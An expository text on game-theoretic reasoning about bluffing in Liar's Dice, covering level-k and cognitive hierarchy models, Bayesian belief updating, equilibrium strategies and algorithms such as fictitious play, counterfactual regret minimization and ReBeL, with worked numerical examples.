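Each player's strategy also depends on their beliefs, which in turn depend on the other players' strategies. Ouyang and colleagues explain that if actions reveal nothing the others will need later, a player can work out the beliefs first and then find the best strategies by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. That isn't possible in Liar's Dice, because Ana's reading of Ben's bid depends on how he expects her to read it. She can avoid this circularity by assuming that he has thought only a limited number of steps ahead.

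## Level-k reasoning: believing, bluffing and doubting

Level-k models avoid circular reasoning about what Ana and Ben expect of each other by starting from a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the other players and follows a fixed habit, such as bidding honestly or at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and plays the best response. A level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and in general a level-k player assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1.

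Level-k reasoning dates from Stahl and Wilson's *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994). Their *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995) described five types of player with limited reasoning, who differ in what they assume about others and in how well they pick the best choice given that assumption.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used a game in which the steps of reasoning are easy to see. In one version, each of 15 to 18 players picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins a prize. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 25. A player who expects everyone to do that picks 12.5, and after n steps the choice is 50 · (1/2)^n. Few of Nagel's players took more than two steps. Each extra step brings a player closer to the only equilibrium, in which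 everyone picks zero, but in a bluffing game extra steps may not bring players any closer to equilibrium.

### A game with one claim

Suppose Ben can make one strong claim and Ana can answer it once. Ben has the dice for the claim with probability 1/3, and he always makes it when he has them. Without them, he can make a modest bid, which wins 30% of the time, or bluff by making the strong claim anyway.

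If Ana challenges the strong claim, she wins if it was a bluff and loses if it was true. If she raises instead, she wins 40% of the time and Ben wins 60%, whatever he holds. (In a real round, her chances after a raise would depend on his dice, but a fixed figure keeps the sums short.)

Ben's overall chance of winning depends on what both of them do:

| | Ana always raises | Ana always challenges |
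|---|---|---|
| Ben never bluffs | 40% | 53% |
| Ben always bluffs | 60% | 33% |

The top left figure, for example, is 1/3 · 60% for the rounds when he has the dice plus 2/3 · 30% for the rounds when he doesn't.

Suppose the anchor is an honest Ben, who never bluffs, and a trusting Ana, who always raises. If Ben is honest, every strong claim is true and a challenge always loses, so Ana should believe him and raise. If she believes every claim, a bluff wins 60% of the time and a modest bid only 30%, so Ben should bluff whenever he lacks the dice. But then two-thirds of his claims are false, so a challenge wins 67% of the time, compared with 40% for a raise, and Ana should challenge every claim. Once she does, a bluff never wins, so Ben should be honest again.

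In the next table, each player's move is the best response to the other player's move in the row above.

| Level | Ben without the dice | Ana on hearing the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bids modestly | Raises |
| 1 | Bluffs | Raises |
| 2 | Bluffs | Challenges |
| 3 | Bids modestly | Challenges |
| 4 | Bids modestly | Raises |

Level 4 is the same as level 0, so the pattern repeats every four levels and never settles. A level-102 player does exactly what a level-2 player does. In no row would both players keep their strategies if they knew what the other was doing. The game does have an equilibrium, but both players randomise in it.

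### Starting from a different bidder

An alternative to the honest anchor is a level-0 Ben who makes the strong claim equally often whether or not his dice support it, and a level-0 Ana who challenges or raises with equal probability.

Two-thirds of this Ben's claims are false, so a level-1 Ana challenges them all. A level-1 Ben is indifferent, because a bluff gets past the coin half the time and then wins 60% of the time, which comes to the same 30% as a modest bid. Modellers usually assume that a player in this position picks at random, so he bluffs half the time. The later levels follow as before:

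| Level | Ben, honest anchor | Ben, random anchor | Ana, trusting anchor | Ana, random anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bluffs | Bluffs half the time | Raises | Challenges |
| 2 | Bluffs | Bids modestly | Challenges | Challenges |
| 3 | Bids modestly | Bids modestly | Challenges | Raises |
| 4 | Bids modestly | Bluffs | Raises | Raises |
| 5 | Bluffs | Bluffs | Raises | Challenges |

The anchor determines whether a level-2 Ben always bluffs or never bluffs, and whether a level-3 Ana doubts everything or believes everything. From level 2 upwards, a player with the random anchor behaves like a player one level higher with the honest anchor. Knowing that a player is level 2 therefore doesn't help predict his bids unless the anchor is also known.

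Most applications use a random anchor. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, defend it because it applies to every game in the same way and stops researchers from tailoring level 0 to the behaviour they want to explain. But it is not fully neutral, because researchers still have to decide which options the random player chooses between. In a two-player round with five dice each, a player who hears "three fours" has 44 possible raises and one possible challenge. If a level-0 player picks evenly among these 45 moves, she challenges 2% of the time, and a level-1 bidder can bluff almost without risk. If she first tosses a coin to decide whether to challenge, she challenges 50% of the time.

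Lin and Palfrey found evidence that this sort of counting matters in the centipede game, where two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. A level-0 player who chooses at random on every turn tends to end the game earlier than one who picks at random from a list of complete plans, such as "take on my third turn". More sophisticated players respond to this, so the model predicts that games will end earlier when people play turn by turn than when they commit to a plan at the start. In data from an earlier experiment, this happened in all three games for which the model predicts it, but not in a fourth, for which it doesn't.

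An honest level-0 player seems a more natural starting point for Liar's Dice, since a beginner is likely to bid on the dice she sees. But this is a guess about beginners that we can't confirm from the theory.

### A mixture of levels

A level-3 Ben is sure that Ana is at level 2. It would be more reasonable for him to allow that she might be at a lower level. A cognitive hierarchy allows for this by having a level-k player best-respond to a mixture of all levels from 0 to k − 1.

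Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution:

share of players at level k = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

The only parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. Level k's share is τ/k times the share of the level below, so high levels soon become rare. An earlier version, *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, derives this distribution from the assumption that working memory makes each further step harder. Camerer and his co-authors suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value of τ for many games.

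Players in this model know the relative sizes of the groups at lower levels but think nobody else has reached their own level. With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many players at level 1 as at level 0, so a level-2 player expects 40% of opponents to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

Ana now needs a rule for responding to a mixture. Let b be the average bluff rate across the kinds of bidder she thinks she might face. Ben has the dice and makes the claim with probability 1/3, and he lacks them and makes it with probability 2b/3. The chance that a claim is false is therefore

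(2b/3) / (1/3 + 2b/3) = 2b / (1 + 2b)

A challenge wins with probability 2b / (1 + 2b), and a raise wins with probability 0.4. Setting these equal gives 1.2b = 0.4, so b = 1/3. Ana should challenge if the average bluff rate is above 1/3 and raise if it is below. By a similar calculation, Ben should bluff if the average rate of challenges is below 1/2.

With the honest anchor and τ = 1.5, the levels come out as follows:

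| Level | Share of players | Bluff rate Ana expects | Ana | Challenge rate Ben expects | Ben without the dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | Raises | – | Bids modestly |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | Raises | 0% | Bluffs |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | Challenges | 0% | Bluffs |
| 3 | 13% | 72% | Challenges | 31% | Bluffs |
| 4 | 5% | 76% | Challenges | 40% | Bluffs |

The cycle disappears because a level-3 Ben expects most lower-level players to believe his bluff, so he no longer returns to honesty. The challenge rate Ben expects rises with his level but never exceeds 44%, so every Ben above level 0 bluffs and every Ana above level 1 challenges.

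The result depends on τ, the average level. If τ is 2, there are enough doubters that a level-4 Ben expects to be challenged 53% of the time, so he and players at higher levels stop bluffing. If τ is below about 0.4, honest bidders are so common that Ana should not challenge at any level. A player using this model in a game therefore needs some idea of how many steps ahead the other players reason, and they may not resemble the average person in an experiment.

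### Learning an opponent's level

The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* presents level-k mainly as an account of how people first respond to a game. Liar's Dice players play repeated rounds against each other, so they can revise their first guesses about each other.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose a simple way to do this. They treat the average level as unknown and give it a Gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/b. (This b is not the bluff rate.) The Gamma density is proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), where λ is the average level. Observing an opponent play at level k multiplies it by the Poisson probability, which is proportional to λ^k · e^(−λ). The result is another Gamma distribution, with k added to a and 1 added to b. After several rounds, the estimate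 is

(a + sum of observed levels) / (b + number of rounds)

So a and b work like a record of earlier rounds. If Ana starts with a = 3 and b = 2, her estimate is 1.5, as if she had already seen two rounds with levels adding up to 3. If Ben then plays five rounds at level 3, her estimate rises to (3 + 15) / (2 + 5), or about 2.6.

This is quick to calculate, but it suits Liar's Dice poorly for two reasons. First, it estimates an average level, which can mislead when the levels go in a circle. If Ben alternates between levels 1 and 3, he bluffs half the time he lacks the dice, but a player at the average, level 2, bluffs every time he lacks them. Second, the Poisson distribution stays spread out however much evidence comes in. If Ben played at level 3 in every round for years, the estimate would approach 3, but Ana would still see only a 22% chance that he would play at level 3 in the next round.

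The formula also assumes that players' levels are observed, but Ana sees only bids and dice. She learns almost nothing about Ben's level from rounds in which he has the dice he bid, and when he has bluffed, he could be at level 1 or level 2.

The remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to the levels. James Bland's chapter *Application: Level-k models* does this for a guessing game, allowing for mistakes so that one odd choice doesn't permanently rule out a level. Suppose Ana uses the honest anchor, thinks Ben is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 3, and assumes that a player departs from his level's move 10% of the time. She sees Ben bluff, and later, after they swap roles, he challenges her strong claim.

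| Ben's level | At first | After he bluffs | After he also challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% | 9% |

Ana can't tell whether Ben is level 1 or level 2 from his bluffs, however often she sees them, because both levels bid the same way. The difference doesn't affect how she should answer his bids, since she should challenge him either way. It matters when she bids, because a level-1 Ben would believe her bluff and a level-2 Ben would catch it.

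Ben may be learning too. In *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*, Ho, Park and Su (2021) let players change level as they revise their beliefs about everyone else's level, and let level-0 players adjust to earlier rounds. They fitted the model to existing data from three games. Both kinds of learning mattered in a guessing game like Nagel's. Only the level-0 adjustment mattered when players acted as competing firms setting output, and only the revision of beliefs about levels mattered in an auction. So Ana has no general rule for which kind to expect from Ben. Zhu and his co-authors, who had not yet run experiments, warn that their estimates may never settle on a fixed value.

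### One step beyond the opponent

If Ana knew Ben's level, she would do best to reason exactly one level deeper, because level k + 1 is defined as the best response to level k. Reasoning further can make her worse off. Against an honest level-0 Ben, a level-1 Ana raises and wins 60% of the time overall. A level-2 Ana expects him to bluff, so she challenges his true claims and wins 47%. Against a level-1 Ben, who always bluffs, challenging wins 67%. A level-4 Ana trusts him again and wins 40%, no better than she would at level 1.

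The same holds in the guessing game. In Nagel's sessions with a target of half the average, the best choice in the first round would have been about 13.5, close to the 12.5 that a player who reasons two steps would choose. A player who worked out the equilibrium and chose zero would have been further from the target.

Still, a player who can think further ahead also has the option of thinking less far. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know*, used simulations to measure what this flexibility is worth. Their zero-order agents expect an opponent to go on doing what she has done most in the past, and choose the best reply. First-order agents consider that the opponent may be predicting them in this way, second-order agents consider that she may be a first-order agent, and so on up to the fourth order. (A zero-order agent already best-responds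 to something, so it corresponds to level 1 with an anchor that repeats past behaviour.)

An agent makes a separate prediction at each order it can manage, and keeps a confidence between 0 and 1 in each order above zero. If s is the agent's learning speed, the confidence c changes after each round as follows:

after a correct prediction: c becomes (1 − s) · c + s

after a wrong prediction: c becomes (1 − s) · c

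With a learning speed of 0.5, two correct predictions raise confidence from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and a mistake then cuts it to 0.375. Confidence in a higher order rises only if the predictions from the lower orders were wrong, which stops agents from crediting their opponents with more thought than the evidence requires. Ana could apply the same rule when she sees Ben bluff by treating him as a level-1 player until he does something that only level 2 explains.

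De Weerd and his co-authors had these agents play four games, usually against an opponent one order lower. In rock-paper-scissors, with 20 games per match, a first-order agent beat a zero-order one at almost any learning speed above 0.1. Second-order agents beat first-order ones by a slightly smaller margin. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and could lose to a slow learner. When fourth-order agents played third-order ones, the faster learner usually won.

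Rock-paper-scissors allows only three predictions, which might have limited the agents that reason at higher orders. So de Weerd and colleagues tried a version with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, but third-order agents still gained little. They also tried Limited Bidding, in which each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins. Players can use each token only once, so they have to plan. On a scale from −1 to 1, the third-order agent averaged more than 0.1 only against an opponent that never learned, and the fourth-order agent did no better than the third-order one.

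The reason is how the less sophisticated player reacts. When a third-order agent meets a second-order one, both begin with simple predictions and move up one order at a time as their opponent does. Eventually the third-order agent plays in a way the second-order agent can't predict. The second-order agent then loses confidence in all its predictions and returns to zero-order play. When the third-order agent adjusts, the second-order agent recognises what its opponent is doing and moves up again. Because the second-order agent keeps changing, the third-order agent can't predict it reliably either.

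Most of the advantages shrank in another variant, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, because players were less predictable. Two different moves beat each move, so knowing what an opponent expects no longer determines her reply. This suggests that a player who suspects the others think further ahead than he does can defend himself by being less predictable. If Ben bluffs with only some of his weak hands, chosen at random, Ana gains less from understanding his reasoning.

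These results support thinking about what an opponent believes, and perhaps what she thinks one believes, but not much beyond that. They probably overstate how easy it is to find the right depth in Liar's Dice. None of the four games involves private dice, so an agent could learn something about its opponent's reasoning from a wrong prediction. When Ben surprises Ana in Liar's Dice, the reason may be his reasoning or his roll. De Weerd and colleagues also found that in rock-paper-scissors an agent gained more from remembering what its opponent had done than from modelling her beliefs, but in Limited Bidding modelling beliefs had benefits that memory alone didn't provide.

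### Several moves in one round

In the one-claim game, Ben moves once and Ana answers. In a real round, he may bid two or three times before anyone challenges, and his second bid can contradict what she assumed about him after the first.

The standard level-k model has trouble with unexpected bids. Suppose Ana, a level-2 player, is certain that Ben is at level 1 and that a level-1 player who has claimed fours always sticks with fours. Ben claims fours, Ana raises, and he switches to twos. Ana gave this zero probability, so updating her beliefs with Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. Lin and Palfrey trace the problem to the model's assumptions that players are certain of each other's level and ignore what has already happened in the game.

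In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy solution, each player starts with a belief about the mix of lower levels among the other players and updates it after every move. Level-0 players have some chance of making any legal move, so these beliefs never rule one out. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2022) extends this to games with private information, where players hold joint beliefs about the others' hands and levels and update both after each move.

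Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben is at level 0 and a 20% chance that he is at level 1. At level 0 he is honest but sometimes makes mistakes. He claims fours 90% of the time when he has the dice for it and 10% of the time when he doesn't. If the bidding comes back to him, he sticks with fours at the same rates. At level 1 he always claims fours and sticks with them.

| Ben | Before he bids | After he claims fours | If he then sticks with fours | If he then switches face |
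|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0, has the dice | 27% | 49% | 51% | 33% |
| Level 0, lacks them | 53% | 11% | 1% | 67% |
| Level 1, has the dice | 7% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Level 1, lacks them | 13% | 27% | 32% | 0% |

His claim makes it more likely that he has the dice, and increases the chance that he is at level 1 from 20% to 41%. Ana now puts the chance that the claim is false at 38%, which is just low enough for her to raise under the rule of the one-claim game. The chance that he lacks the dice falls to 33% if he sticks with fours and rises to 67% if he switches, in which case she can also be sure that he is at level 0.

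Ben's hand and level were unrelated before he bid, but his bid links them. The chance that he has the dice is 82% if he is at level 0 and only 33% if he is at level 1. Ana has to work out both together, because tracking them separately would lose this connection.

Lin and Palfrey prove that once a player has ruled out a level, it stays ruled out for the rest of the game. In Lin's version, players never rule out a hand, because a level-0 player might make any move with any hand. Ruling out levels permanently is a weakness in practice, because the model assumes that players above level 0 never make mistakes. If a level-1 Ben misheard Ana's bid and switched to twos, Ana would become convinced that he was honest by habit. Allowing every level a small chance of error, as Bland does, would prevent this.

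Learning within a round also differs from learning between rounds. In *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games* (Ho and Su, 2010), players use past games to improve their guesses about each other, but their beliefs stay fixed during a game. Lin and Palfrey's players update their beliefs after each move and expect others to do the same. A higher-level bluffer would realise that switching face gives him away, and would count that against bluffing in the first place.

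Schipper and Zhou (2023), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, dispute that a mixture is necessary. In their model, a player assumes that her opponent is at the highest level below her own that fits everything he has done so far. A level-2 Ana would start by treating Ben as a level-1 bluffer, judge his claim 67% likely to be false, and challenge it immediately. If she had raised instead and he had then switched face, she would have moved him down to level 0. This rule doesn't require her to estimate how common each level is, but it makes her suspicious of everyone until their play shows that they are simpler than she assumed. Schipper and Zhou suggest that the cognitive hierarchy may suit situations where people have had time to learn what others are like, and that their own model may suit unfamiliar ones. By that reasoning, Ana might use a mixture with friends she plays every week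 and the simpler rule with strangers.

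## Equilibrium: when beliefs about bluffing are correct

In the one-claim game, Ben and Ana keep cycling through strategies because each answers the other's fixed habit with another fixed habit. The cycle stops when each randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing strategy. Their strategies then form an equilibrium.

### Bluffing and challenging rates

In equilibrium, Ben bluffs with a third of his weak hands and Ana challenges half of his strong claims, which are the break-even rates from the cognitive hierarchy. Ben's bluffing makes 40% of his strong claims false, so Ana wins as often by challenging as by raising. Because she challenges half of those claims, Ben wins 30% of the time when he bluffs, the same as with a modest bid.

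At these rates Ben wins 46.7% of rounds and Ana wins 53.3%, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Ana correctly believes that 40% of Ben's claims are false, but she can't tell which ones.

Each player's rate depends on the other player's options. If Ben's modest bid won 45% of the time instead of 30%, his bluff rate would stay at a third, because that rate would still make Ana indifferent. Ana would challenge only a quarter of his claims instead of half, because a bluff would have to win more often to be worth making.

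### One die each

Burcsi and Nagy exactly solve an endgame in which two players have one n-sided die each and there are no wilds. Their strategy for the first player is to name the face he rolled, unless it is a one, in which case he names a higher face at random. If the second player raises, the first player challenges.

Suppose the dice have six faces and he opens with "one four". He always makes this bid with a four and makes it one time in five with a one, so the chance that he has a four is 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 5/6. Before he spoke, it was 1/6. The second player's best answer depends on her own die:

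| Second player's die | Best answer | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Five or six | Bid one of that face | 100% |
| Four | Bid "two fours" | 83% |
| One, two or three | Challenge | 17% |

Weighting these rows by 2/6, 1/6 and 3/6 gives her a 20/36 chance of winning, or 56%. Her chance is higher after a low bid, which she can more often beat with her own die. It is 30/36 after "one two" and 10/36 after "one six". The five possible openings are equally likely, and her average chance over them is also 20/36.

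If she plays this way, the first player can't gain by bluffing differently. When he has a one, his bluff wins only if her die matches the face he named, because she then believes him and bids two of that face. The chance of a match is one in six whichever face he names.

To prove that the solution is an equilibrium, Burcsi and Nagy work from both sides. They show that the first player's strategy holds the second player to 20/36 whatever she does, and that her strategy guarantees her at least 20/36 whatever he does. For n faces, the figure is

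[n(n + 1)/2 − 1] / n²

Without the −1, this is the chance that her die is at least as high as his. So the result is almost the same as if they had compared dice, with ties going to her. Bluffing wins him one more of the 36 outcomes, the one where he has a one and her die matches his bluff.

The solution isn't unique. If the first player said "one six" whenever he had a one, the second player's best chance of winning would still be 20/36, but "one six" would be true only half the time and every other opening bid would always be true. An equilibrium can therefore determine how often each player wins but not how much to believe a particular bid.

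Equilibrium does not always involve bluffing. Burcsi and Nagy solve the game for three-sided dice with threes wild. The first player bids two of whatever he has rolled, which tells the second player his roll. She can do nothing useful with the information, and he wins 5/9 of the time. Without wilds, the second player would win 5/9 of the time.

### How much to trust a high claim

*Models for the Game of Liar's Dice* (Ferguson and Ferguson, 1991) studies simplified games in which "a player must occasionally lie and the other must detect the lie" (quoted in Skeleton Code Machine). Burcsi and Nagy cite Ferguson and Ferguson for a continuous variant, where the hidden roll can take any value in a range.

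A simple game of this type shows how trust should vary with the size of a claim. Ben draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and claims that it is at least y. Ana can challenge the claim, or accept it and try to beat y with her own draw. Her draw beats y with probability 1 − y, so the claim must be false with the same probability for her to be indifferent between challenging and accepting. A claim of 0.9 should be false 10% of the time, and a claim of 0.5 half the time.

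For every true claim of y, Ben therefore needs (1 − y)/y false ones. Suppose he tells the truth when his number is above some cut-off a and bluffs when it is below. Adding up the false claims he needs between a and 1 gives −ln a − (1 − a). This has to equal a, the share of draws he bluffs with, so ln a = −1 and a = 1/e, or about 0.37. He wins 1 − 1/e of the time, or 63%. (With a six-sided die in place of the continuous draw, he wins 68%.)

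Ana has to accept a claim of y with probability 1/(ey) for Ben to be indifferent between bluffs. She accepts every claim of 0.37 and only 37% of claims close to 1. So she challenges the highest claims most often, even though they are the most likely to be true. If she accepted them more often, Ben would make only high claims when he bluffs.

### Averaging over the cycle

Few versions of Liar's Dice can be solved by hand. Even with one six-sided die per player, the game has 24,576 information sets, according to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses it to test learning algorithms. Computers find equilibria by playing against themselves and averaging the results.

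The simplest method is fictitious play, which Ganzfried (2020), in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, describes as a best response, in every round, to the average of what the opponent has done so far. After round t, a player's average strategy becomes

(1 − 1/t) · old average + (1/t) · latest best response

Suppose Ben and Ana do this in the one-claim game, where Ben starts out honest and Ana starts out trusting. In each round, both state what they would do if they had to choose. Ben plans to bluff if Ana's average challenge rate is below 1/2, and Ana plans to challenge if Ben's average bluff rate is above 1/3. A player who is indifferent repeats their previous plan.

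| Rounds so far | Ben's average bluff rate | Ana's average challenge rate | What changes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% | Ben stops bluffing |
| 13 | 31% | 85% | Ana stops challenging |
| 23 | 17% | 48% | Ben starts bluffing |
| 29 | 34% | 38% | Ana starts challenging |
| 37 | 49% | 51% | Ben stops bluffing |
| 55 | 33% | 67% | Ana stops challenging |
| 75 | 24% | 49% | Ben starts bluffing |
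| 86 | 34% | 43% | Ana starts challenging |
| 99 | 42% | 51% | Ben stops bluffing |

Their plans keep cycling as the levels did, but the averages settle toward 1/3 and 1/2. Each new round moves the averages less than the one before, so they overshoot by smaller and smaller amounts. After 191 rounds, they are 40% and 50%. Ganzfried notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the averages in fictitious play always converge to an equilibrium.

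A player should use the average from the process, so Ben should bluff with a randomly chosen third of his weak hands. If he copied the sequence itself, he would bluff in long runs that Ana could spot.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most programs for bluffing games instead update using regret. A player's regret for a move is how much better it would have done than the move actually played. Neller and Lanctot illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a game. A player who loses with rock against paper regrets not playing paper by 1, since that would have been a draw, and regrets not playing scissors by 2. In the next game she chooses in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If she then plays scissors and loses to rock, her regrets for that game are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. Her totals are now 1, 3 and 2 for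 rock, paper and scissors, so her next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

This would be a poor way to play against a person, because an opponent who made the same calculations could predict her bias and exploit it. It works in self-play, where both sides keep adjusting to each other. The strategy in any one round can be erratic, but in a two-player zero-sum game the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

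Counterfactual regret minimization applies the method separately to every information set:

1. Start with all legal moves equally likely everywhere.
2. Given both players' current strategies, calculate how well each move would do at each information set.
3. Add each move's regret to its running total, weighted by the chance that the dice and the opponent's moves would lead there.
4. Choose moves in the next round in proportion to their positive totals.
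5. After many rounds, use the average strategy.

"Counterfactual" refers to the weighting in the third step, which leaves out the probability that the player's own choices lead to that point in the game. If the weighting included this probability, then once Ben stopped bluffing, he would learn nothing more about how to play after a bluff, so he might never find out that bluffing had become worthwhile again.

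In Liar's Dice, counterfactual regret minimization can get much closer to equilibrium than fictitious play. Brown and colleagues ran both for 1,024 rounds on a game with one six-sided die per player and measured exploitability, the average amount an opponent could gain by playing a best response. Exploitability was 0.002 for the first method and 0.039 for fictitious play. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, 0.039 is about two extra losses in every hundred games.

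### Two-player Dudo

When each player has five dice, there are far too many information sets to store, let alone update repeatedly. Neller and Hnath reduced the total for two-player Dudo from over 290 quintillion to under 22 million by keeping only part of the bidding history.

If a player remembers only the last three bids, the 2^60 complete histories shrink to 36,051 sets of up to three bids. This gives about nine million information sets for a round in which each player has five dice. Rounds with fewer dice add more information sets.

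A player who forgets an opponent's earlier bids may lose evidence about that opponent's dice. The loss is smaller if players took the earlier bids into account when making later ones, as Ana took account of Ben's opening when she bid "four fives". Still, a strategy close to equilibrium among forgetful players could have weaknesses that an opponent with a full memory could exploit.

The standard algorithm was too slow even for the smaller game because it follows every sequence of bids separately. Many sequences end in the same three bids, so the algorithm visited the same information sets repeatedly, and the number of visits grew exponentially with the length of the bidding. Neller and Hnath held both players' strategies fixed throughout each round of training. All visits to an information set then used the same strategy, so the program could combine them and process that set once. With this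 change, their program became the first to calculate an approximate equilibrium for the full two-player game.

### Searching over public beliefs

Instead of storing a complete strategy, a program can work out each move during play, as chess programs do by looking a few moves ahead and evaluating the resulting positions. In Liar's Dice, however, a position has no fixed value. The same strong claim, made with the same dice, is worth more to Ben if he rarely bluffs than if he always does.

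ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, solves this by including beliefs in the position. The resulting position, called a public belief state, consists of what everyone has seen and a spectator's estimate of how likely each player is to hold each possible hand. For two players with one six-sided die each, it contains twelve probabilities, the last bid and whose turn it is. With five dice each, it would contain 504 probabilities.

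In the Liar's Dice tests, ReBeL looks two moves ahead. It runs many rounds of self-play on that small part of the game. In each round, it uses Bayes' rule and the current strategy to update the beliefs at the end of the lookahead, and a neural network estimates the value of each possible hand given those beliefs. The program averages the results, uses them to train the network, moves to one of the positions at the end of the lookahead and starts again.

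ReBeL doesn't know the strategy behind a real opponent's bids, so its beliefs may be wrong and could make it predictable, as in the double-stakes rock-paper-scissors example. To address this, Brown and colleagues stop the self-play at a random round and assume that everyone has been following the strategy from that round. ReBeL might still play rock with certainty on one occasion, but this does no harm if it plays rock 40% of the time overall. They prove that with an accurate enough network, ReBeL's average play is close to equilibrium even if it doesn't know the opponent's strategy.

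In the game with one six-sided die each, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.024. Applying counterfactual regret minimization to the whole game did better, at 0.002, but this method soon becomes impractical as games get bigger. ReBeL is also limited, because its list of probabilities grows with the number of possible hands.

### Improving a strategy during play

Programs can also combine the two approaches by preparing a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improving part of it when they reach a decision. The difficulty is again what to assume about the opponent's earlier moves. If Ana assumes that Ben has followed the blueprint, she knows how likely he is to have each hand and can calculate a good reply. If he has bluffed more often than the blueprint would, her reply may be worse than the blueprint's.

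*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* examines a safer method. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent can, with each possible hand, either play on or stop and take the result he could already get against the blueprint. If playing on gains him nothing with any hand, the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint.

But it may not be any better. The paper's example is a guessing game in which a player can choose heads, choose tails or forfeit, and forfeiting is always the worst choice. A blueprint that forfeits half the time counts as a solution to the modified game, because the opponent stops before the forfeit can reduce the player's payoff. The proposed fix is to assume that the opponent plays on with at least a tiny probability for every hand, in proportion to how likely that hand is under the blueprint. Forfeiting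 then lowers the program's expected payoff, so the program avoids it.

This change reduced exploitability by more than half in some tests, including Liar's Dice with one four-sided die per player. When the methods played each other, assuming the opponent had followed the blueprint worked well in Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids, but badly in Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice per player. The safe method with the fix did consistently well in both games.

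### What equilibrium guarantees

With two players, an equilibrium strategy protects a player whose beliefs about the opponent are wrong. Ben wins 46.7% of one-claim rounds if he bluffs with a third of his weak hands, whether Ana challenges every claim or none. He wins less than half because the player making the claim is at a disadvantage. If they swap roles after each round, a player who plays the equilibrium strategy in both roles wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

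This depends on the game being zero-sum between two players. With three players, a change that hurts Ana may benefit Cleo instead of Ben, or both of them. Suppose all three choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails. If Ana chooses heads, as in the first equilibrium, while Ben and Cleo choose tails, as in the second, all three are using equilibrium strategies, but Ana loses two dollars. Everyone choosing at random is also an equilibrium, but if Ana does so while Ben and Cleo always choose tails, she loses a dollar a game on average.

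Equilibria are also harder to find with more players. Ganzfried reports that counterfactual regret minimization reached an approximate equilibrium in a tiny three-player poker game but not in a larger one. In his own tests on randomly generated games with three to five players, fictitious play got closer to equilibrium than counterfactual regret minimization in eight of nine game sizes and tied with it in the other. Neither method is certain to converge in such games, but the strategies they find can still perform well. In the tiny poker game, an equilibrium strategy beat various programs written for a class project.

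Even with two players, an equilibrium strategy may not win as often as possible against a weak opponent. Some mistakes lower the opponent's chance of winning even if the equilibrium player doesn't adjust to them. In Burcsi and Nagy's game, a second player who challenges when her die matches the bid, instead of bidding two of that face, wins 44% of the time rather than 56%. But bluffing too much or too little may not hurt the opponent at all. If Ana challenges half of Ben's claims, she wins 53% of rounds whether he always bluffs or never does. Neller and Lanctot describe the related open problem of finding which of several equilibrium strategies gains most from opponents' errors.

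To exploit Ben's bluffing habits, Ana has to risk doing worse than she would at equilibrium if she is wrong about them. Compared with equilibrium play, challenging every claim gains her 13 percentage points if Ben always bluffs and loses her 7 if he never does. Between these two possibilities, challenging every claim is therefore better on average if the chance that he always bluffs is more than one in three.

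## Why and how to discount other players' claims

Most players have neither an equilibrium strategy to follow nor a reliable bid model for each opponent. A simple way to allow for doubt is to believe each bid only partly:

belief = w × (chance if the bid is sincere) + (1 − w) × (chance before the bid)

The trust weight w runs from 0, where Ana ignores Ben's bid, to 1, where she treats it as sincere. Here, "sincere" means that Ben chose the bid from his dice in the way Ana assumes, which may include some bluffing. In the "three fours" example, she assumed that he bluffed occasionally, and his bid raised her estimate of the chance that it was true from 20% to 58%. With w = 0.5, her estimate rises only halfway, to about 39%.

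This changes her move, because if the bid has a 39% chance of being true, a challenge wins 61% of the time, while her best raise, "three fives", is true 56% of the time. She should raise only if w is above about 0.69.

### When the rule is exact

The rule looks like a rough compromise, but it agrees exactly with Bayes' rule if Ben makes some of his bids without looking at his dice. Let s be the chance that he looks. Let m be how often he makes this bid when he looks, averaged over all his hands, and r how often he makes it when he doesn't. The chance that he has a particular hand and makes the bid is then

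chance of the hand × [s × (chance of the bid with that hand) + (1 − s) × r]

Dividing by the total over all hands gives the linear rule, with

w = s·m / [s·m + (1 − s)·r]

This is the chance that Ben looked at his dice, given that he made the bid. If he looked, Ana should use the posterior from her bid model. If he didn't, his bid contains no information about them, and she should use the prior.

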